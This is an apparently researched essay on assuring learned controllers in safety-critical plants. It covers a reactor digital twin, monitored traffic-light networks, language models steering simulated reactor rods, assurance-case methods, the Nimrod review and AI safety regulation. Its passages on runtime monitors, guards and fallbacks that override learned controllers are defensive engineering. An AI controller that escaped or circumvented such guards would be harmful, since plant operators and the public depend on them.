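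Accuracy was a bigger problem. A neural network's estimates of neutron flux differed by an average of 3.6% from the simulator that had produced its training data, but by 17.8% from measurements taken with gold foils in the reactor. The two figures cover different positions, so they aren't directly comparable, but anyone relying on the first would have greatly underestimated the second. Over two cycles of starting up, changing power and shutting down, the twin's predictions of reactor power were off by 9.2% on average.

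The auxiliary rod's ultrasonic position sensor gave false readings because of reflections from nearby objects, so the team moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Theos and colleagues also describe an anomaly detector with an example false-alarm rate of 5%. At one check a second, that would mean 180 false alarms an hour, so the detector needs the extra margin and the averaging over time that they propose.

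A related design gives learned components more influence. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, presented a semi-autonomous system in which rules first limit the available actions. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then forecasts the result of each remaining action. Finally, a scoring system excludes any action that would violate a safety constraint and chooses among the rest. If the exclusion relies on the transformer's forecasts, as the order of steps suggests, a wrong forecast could let an unsafe action through, and the reactor's independent safety system would have to stop it.

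That safety system needs correct measurements. Between October 2019 and September 2020, PUR-1 ran at about three times its licensed maximum of 12 kilowatts because of calibration errors in newly installed instruments, according to *Three Times the Licensed Power for Nearly a Year* on the unofficial website Campus Alert Archive. The excess was too small to damage the fuel, and the episode came years before the remote-control test. If a controller and a shutdown limit both use a reading that is a third of the true power, the controller can hold that reading on target for a year without tripping the limit.

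### Traffic lights with two monitors

In *RADICS* (2021), Wheatman, Chen and colleagues simulated the traffic lights of a two-by-two street grid and compared the same learned controller with and without its guard. Announcements of real trials lack this direct comparison. The researchers trained the controller, a neural network, for 80 million steps, about a week of computing, with 500 cars an hour entering at each of the grid's eight entrances. The backup was a conventional timer.

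A black-box monitor measured the average speed of all the cars. A second, "white-box" monitor was meant to estimate how well the network would perform, but the tested version did not examine the network's weights. Instead, it simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic every ten seconds and predicted the average speed. The system switched to the timer when either the measured or predicted speed fell below 4 metres per second. It switched back to the network once at least a minute had passed and both speeds were above 5 metres per second.

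After about 17 minutes, the researchers changed the traffic for five minutes. One entrance still received 500 cars an hour, but the others received only 100. They then restored the original traffic for 20 minutes. The table gives average speeds in metres per second:

| Controller | Familiar traffic | Changed traffic | Familiar traffic again | Whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
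| Network alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Network with black-box monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Network with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The network failed when most of the cars disappeared, which few testers would have thought of as a harder case. Five bad minutes, and the slow recovery after them, were enough to make it worse than the timer over the whole run. Ignoring the recovery, the network alone loses its advantage if the changed traffic lasts more than 20% of the time:

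0.62 / (0.62 + 2.48) = 0.20

The network gains 0.62 over the timer in familiar traffic and loses 2.48 in changed traffic. With both monitors, the loss shrinks to 0.84 and the break-even share of changed traffic rises to 42%. The second monitor helped because it predicted the slowdown. With only the black-box monitor, control alternated between the network and the timer.

These figures measure speed rather than safety, and they come from one simulated run of 42 minutes, with a disturbance the researchers chose because they knew the network handled it badly. Even the best arrangement was slower than the timer while the disturbance lasted. Wheatman and colleagues state that the method requires that no single decision can cause a complete failure and that an acceptable backup exists. Traffic control meets the first condition because jams build up gradually, but a protective relay does not, because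 it must disconnect a damaged power line within a fraction of a second.

### Language models at the controls of a simulated reactor

Learned control of nuclear reactors has mostly remained in simulation. For example, *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with PID control in a simplified reactor model. The controllers had to turn the drums that regulate a microreactor so that its power followed demand.

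*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model, with 360 million parameters, that writes out a sequence of control-rod movements. A physics simulator then determines whether the reactor ends up close enough to the requested power. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 simulated scenarios, the share of attempts that ended within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92%, and errors above 10% disappeared from the tests.

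That is a large improvement, but still far from a safety argument. Each version went through 2,000 test runs. If a version produced no errors above 10% in those runs, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95% confidence. The task was also only a single change of power under normal conditions. Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover abnormal operation, sensor faults or estimates of uncertainty, and they propose the model as one component among independent layers of protection.

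The training data gave balanced coverage to four ways of moving the rods, yet in 95% of runs the model moved a single bank of rods. The researchers see this as the model settling on a more reliable strategy, and they may be right. But an assessor can't infer from balanced training data that the controller will behave in a balanced way, so tests have to sample the commands it actually issues.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the company MSBAI, in which learned models propose actions, explicit rules check them, and validated physics calculations determine the final decision. They think language models should not automate consequential safety decisions but can translate an operator's intentions into a form the system can use.

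Grosvenor and colleagues' strongest results come from outside the reactor field, mainly from aerodynamics and space operations. On aircraft shapes that were new to the system, it raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%. The 26% that failed wasted little more than computer time, but a reactor controller could not be allowed to fail that often. For reactors, they describe several of the necessary parts as research targets.

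### The cases side by side

| Case | Authority of the learned part | Guard or fallback | Kind of evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google data centres | Direct control of cooling | Local constraint checks, conventional rules, operators | Before-and-after comparison over nine months | Energy use down 12%, later about 30% |
| Two commercial sites | Direct control of cooling | Constraints and a conventional controller | Live trials, with the two controllers taking turns | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% |
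| Jiangsu grid | Calculated voltage settings | Control-centre system and staff | Numerical studies on real grid snapshots | Better voltages and lower losses in the studies |
| Canadian water plant | Predictions only | None needed for predictions | Data from a working plant | Continued learning improved accuracy |
| PUR-1 | In the loop, but its direct control of the rod is unconfirmed | Weak auxiliary rod, separate safety system | Announcement of a live test, plus a technical paper on the twin | Remote power adjustment, with no published error or duration for the learned part |
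| RADICS | Direct control of traffic lights | Two monitors and a timer | One simulation | Faster than the timer overall, slower during the disturbance |
| Language model for a reactor | Direct control of simulated rods | Proposed, not tested | 2,000 simulated runs per version | 92% of attempts within 1% of the target |

In the live cases where a learned component had direct control, the process was slow and a conventional controller already worked. Evidence of learned control is weakest for the most ambitious uses, on reactors and transmission grids. Starting with the easier cases is sensible, but it means that success in cooling provides little evidence about faster plants that have no safe resting state.

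### What successful operation leaves unknown

The cooling system's nine-month trial was long for a learned controller but short for establishing safety. Even if the system had run continuously at one site without a dangerous failure, those 6,600 hours would only show, at 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than about once every three months. Several sites would supply more hours, but the system improved as it collected data, so the hours would not all come from the same version of the controller.

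A guard makes the record harder to interpret. A year without an accident is evidence that the guard works if it intervened often, but the network may be poor. If the guard never intervened, as in the microgrid's 100 ordinary runs, the record is little evidence of whether the guard would work when needed.

Companies also have more reason to announce savings than abandoned trials. Suppose 20 owners try a learned controller, ten of the trials end badly, and only the ten successes become public. A reader who treated those ten as a fair sample would calculate, with 95% confidence, that at most 26% of trials fail, when the true figure is 50%. Longer trials would not correct this error, because the failures would still be missing from the sample.

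Owners could reduce the problem by announcing each trial before it starts and reporting the results whether or not it succeeds. They would also need to publish the hours run with each version of the network, the number of commands the guard rejected, and every return to conventional control. A cooling plant's control system can log all of this automatically, and the figures would be useful even if the controller saved no energy.

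## The assurance argument and what regulators accept

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains how evidence such as operating logs, proofs, test results and wiring diagrams fits together, because none of these shows by itself that a plant is safe. An owner or regulator needs that explanation before deciding whether to allow a controller into service. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, make the assurance case the last of their eight engineering steps.

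### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tank's upper float switch fails on at most 0.0023 of demands". Evidence is something other people can inspect, such as a record of 1,300 successful trips. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: a worse switch would probably have failed at least once in 1,300 trips, provided the test trips resembled real ones. If a technician lifted the float by hand every time, the argument fails even though the record is genuine, because rising water might not lift a float stuck with limescale.

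Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, a circle holds a piece of evidence, and a rounded rectangle holds context. A short case against overflow of the tank could look like this:

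| Element | Content | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal 1 | The tank overflows at most once in 5,000 years | Goals 2 to 5 |
| Context | The operating envelope | Hazard analysis |
| Strategy | An overflow requires a dangerous control failure and a failure of the float switch, so multiply the two | Arithmetic |
| Goal 2 | Control fails dangerously at most 0.088 times a year | Analysis of the guard, override logs |
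| Goal 3 | The float switch fails on at most 0.0023 of demands | 1,300 successful trips |
| Goal 4 | No single cause disables both | Survey of power, wiring and shared parts |
| Goal 5 | The pump adds at most 0.5 metres a minute and stops within two minutes | Measurements on the installed pump |

The network hardly appears in the safety argument, because the guard has to work whatever the network does. The network's quality matters for a separate claim, that the guard overrides the network no more than three times a month.

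### Evidence about the trained network

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for supporting claims about the learned part. Each of its six stages has a GSN template that engineers fill in.

| Stage | On the tank |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | State the network's task and the requirement that the system's engineers have given it: at most three overrides a month |
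| Requirements | Turn this into something measurable, such as how often the network commands "run" at readings above 8.3 metres |
| Data | Show that the demand records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, including frosts and holidays |
| Learning | Record the training choices and test the network during development |
| Verification | Test it on data that its developers have not used, or prove the property |
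| Deployment | Show that it still meets the requirement on the installed computer with the real sensors |

AMLAS starts after the hazard analysis, so it cannot correct an analysis that missed a hazard. It also leaves engineers to decide how much evidence is enough. A team can document every choice of data and still not know how often the network will fail. Its templates are most useful for exposing gaps, such as incomplete training records.

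### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires that the higher claim must follow if the lower claims are true, whereas in many assurance cases the lower claims only make the top claim likely. Any extra condition needed for the higher claim to follow becomes a claim of its own. Goal 4 is such a condition, because multiplying the two failure figures is wrong unless it holds.

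Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a network fails, on average, in one run out of 10,000. It has a 99% chance of passing 100 test runs, while a perfect network is certain to pass them. The likelihood ratio is only 1.01, so 100 clean runs provide almost no evidence of whether this rare failure exists.

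A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might be wrong. The team writes it into the case, then refutes it with evidence, changes the design or the claim, or records the doubt and justifies accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the result to be indefeasible, meaning no credible new information would change the decision.

Goal 4 is the tank's weakest step. The first two figures already use up the whole allowance of one overflow in 5,000 years, which leaves nothing for shared causes. Suppose the owner tests the float switch for three weeks and shows, with about 3,000 successful trips, that it fails on at most 0.001 of demands. If c is the share of control failures whose cause also disables the switch, then

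0.088 × (c + 0.001) ≤ 1/5,000, so c ≤ 0.00127

For the argument to hold, no more than one control failure in about 790 can have a shared cause. Showing this by counting failures, at 95% confidence, would take about 2,360 control failures, none with a shared cause, or almost 27,000 years of operation. Goal 4 therefore depends on the survey, and it can fail if the survey misses a single part.

An engineer checking the wiring might find that the guard and the float switch stop the pump through the same contactor, the heavy relay that connects the motor to its supply. Its contacts can weld together, and then neither device can stop the pump. One weld every 1,000 years would cause overflows at five times the tolerable rate, unless somebody cut the power in time. Contacts also wear with every start, so a network that starts the pump more often than the old controller did makes a weld more likely.

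The fix is to add a second contactor in series that only the float switch operates. A diagram with "wiring survey" in a circle would have looked just as complete without the second contactor.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Diverse programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that a different multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no demand will ever make it fail through a design fault. The probability that it is imperfect is p_B. If either channel alone can make the plant safe, then

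P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the system fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.

Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. For known values of p_A and p_B, A's failure on a given demand therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. This reasoning does not justify multiplying two failure rates.

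With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻²,

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

About 3,000 failure-free tests support the figure for A at 95% confidence, whereas testing the whole system to 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000. A can be opaque because the formula uses only its failure rate, but the tests must be repeated if A is retrained. The figure for B has to come from understanding its design, so B should be something simple, such as a float switch or a few lines of checked code.

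Perfection here refers to the design, so it does not rule out failures from wear. If the float switch also breaks down on 0.0023 of demands, independently of A, the bound rises to 10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.0023), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The formula covers only failures to act. On a power grid, a simple channel that disconnects a generator needlessly can cause harm, so engineers need a separate bound for needless disconnections.

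The harder condition concerns the estimates. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and one mistake can make both too low. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that both channels are useless:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that engineers designed both channels around the same wrong figure for the pump's flow. The bound is then about 10⁻³, a hundred times worse than before. Better tests of A or a stricter proof of B would barely change it, but an independent measurement of the pump's flow could.

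### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct. The design flaw that allowed fuel to reach the duct had been in the aircraft for decades.

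The best chance to find the flaw had come a few years earlier, when BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the case as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without checking it properly.

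This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite it, because the people who write them have to show that a system is safe. Analysts who have to show how it could be unsafe will look in different places. A water company whose old controller never caused an overflow could easily make the Nimrod mistake with a new one.

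Haddon-Cave also described a wider problem of paper compliance in military safety cases. The cases were too long, outside contractors wrote them with little help from the people who flew or maintained the aircraft, and nobody kept them up to date. An auditor who checks only that each required document exists would pass such a case.

### Confidence figures without support

Some researchers assign a confidence figure to each claim and use these figures to calculate confidence in the top claim. The result depends heavily on how the doubts about the claims are related. If a case needs 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 36% if the doubts are independent. It is 95% if all the claims share a single doubt, and it could be zero if no two claims can be false at the same time.

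Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument in 2017 and found that they can give implausible answers. Proponents had usually supported their methods with a worked example instead of an experiment or a historical test.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a more limited use of confidence scores. Their framework tracks a score for each claim during operation and reopens the claim when the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. This is a reasonable way to prompt a review, but the score needs its own evidence before anyone treats it as a probability of safety. Simpler triggers, such as a pump taking more than 110 seconds to stop, are easier to defend because they are based on measurements.

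### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases work. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for NASA. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and collected evidence for and against each. Such interviews can show how an assurance case helped people find a gap, but not how often engineers would have found it without one. Comparing accident rates would not settle the question quickly either, because accidents are rare and industries differ in many ways besides their use of assurance cases.

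Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, and that Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted shorter "risk cases", written in-house and easy to understand. Checklists have failed too, as in the certification of the 737 MAX.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that a written argument gives outsiders something to challenge. This is the strongest point in favour of written arguments, but it holds only if somebody has the skill, time and authority to reject one. A sensible owner of a learned controller would pay a second team to find defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and would judge that team by the ones it finds.

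### Functional-safety standards

Regulators generally approve a system for a particular use, rather than a component on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A network that its vendor calls safe would therefore still need an argument that it is safe for use on the owner's tank.

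The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. When it was published, mature functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and some forbade it. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

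TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards can cover Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and ways to check them. No adequate methods are known for Class III.

Usage levels then describe the AI's role. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, B1 and B2 cover AI that helps to develop one, C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and D covers AI that cannot affect it. An owner might assign the tank's network to level D, then discover that it wears out the contactor the float switch depends on and so belongs in level C.

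ISO/IEC also warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the function's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. This is a reason against using a water-treatment model that keeps learning in service, no matter how much better it predicts, unless conventional parts provide the safety function.

A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN's project page, describes a first part to be used with existing functional-safety standards. Like TR 5469, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and AI as a development tool. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Owners can use the drafts to prepare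 but cannot yet claim compliance with a finished standard.

### Nuclear regulators

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that nuclear plants used AI only for purposes unrelated to safety. US rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but any AI on a digital platform had to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems.

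In an October 2024 assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), researchers checked more than 500 regulatory guides for gaps. The NRC concluded that the framework was generally sufficient, although the researchers found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The largest group concerned periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides imply a person does. The guides on safety software were adequate in principle but might need additions for AI. It was also unclear whether AI systems should have switches that hand control back to operators.

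"Generally sufficient" means that the rules allow an application, not that the NRC knows what evidence would justify approving one. Most of the regulations state what must happen but not who or what must do it. That flexibility helps an applicant with a new kind of controller, but the applicant must supply the assurance argument.

The NRC's most relevant proposal is Part 57, a licensing framework for very small reactors and others with similar risks. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) defines remote operation as commanding the reactor from outside the site boundary. More surprisingly, its definition of autonomous operation covers operating and safety functions that work without human intervention, external commands or "active control system input", in normal conditions and in accidents. NRC slides likewise describe reactors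 that can prevent or mitigate accidents without active systems or operators.

Safety in such a reactor comes mainly from its physics. A learned controller could presumably still adjust the reactor's power, as long as no command could cause an unacceptable release. The PUR-1 experiment followed the same logic by using a weak auxiliary rod. The proposal therefore gives little support for licensing a large reactor on the basis of a sophisticated controller.

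NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections, and its staffing rules would reflect the smaller role of operators. With fewer people on site to notice that an assumption has failed, monitoring would have to detect more of these failures.

The details are not settled. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June 2026. A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule, but the NRC appears not to have issued it by early December.

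*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC did complete a different rule in October, the first major change to its reactor regulations under that order. Applicants for commercial licences may now use test data from government demonstration reactors, though the NRC will still evaluate the data independently. For a learned controller, such data would help only if the applicant also explained why the commercial plant resembles the demonstration reactor.

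In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of non-binding principles. Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise them as modular design, risk management, secure design and continuous oversight. They compare their inspection robot with the principles, but this is their own assessment and not a regulator's approval.

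### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it is meant to be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk AI must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no failure rate, so providers must argue that their system's accuracy and robustness are suitable.

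It is unclear which controllers the category includes. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A learned monitor that shuts down the tank's pump would fit this description. The network that runs the pump every day fits it less well, but the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An independent float switch would strengthen the case that the network is not a safety component, though it might not settle the question.

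These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Providers of infrastructure safety components assess their own compliance, without an outside body. This saves time and money, but it removes an independent review that might catch a flawed safety case like the one for the Nimrod aircraft.

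### Guidance for operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers far more plants than the nuclear rules do, but it is voluntary. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also say that AI systems may not meet the safety standards these plants require, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

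The guidance advises keeping a human in the loop for active control. Taken literally, this would mean 1,440 approvals a day for the tank, and an operator who clicks "accept" every minute soon stops reading. For AI that changes control logic, the guidance offers a more practical option, which is to involve people when a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change of state shows they are needed. On the tank, an operator could approve new weights, wider limits and any return of control to the network after repeated overrides, while the guard checks each command.

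CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, and to add the AI's failure states to their safety procedures and incident plans. It also advises them to negotiate for control over when AI features are on or off, and to require vendors to report signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms are worth settling before purchase, because a water company that can't switch off the model inside a pump controller has no conventional controller to fall back on, even if its assurance case relies on one.
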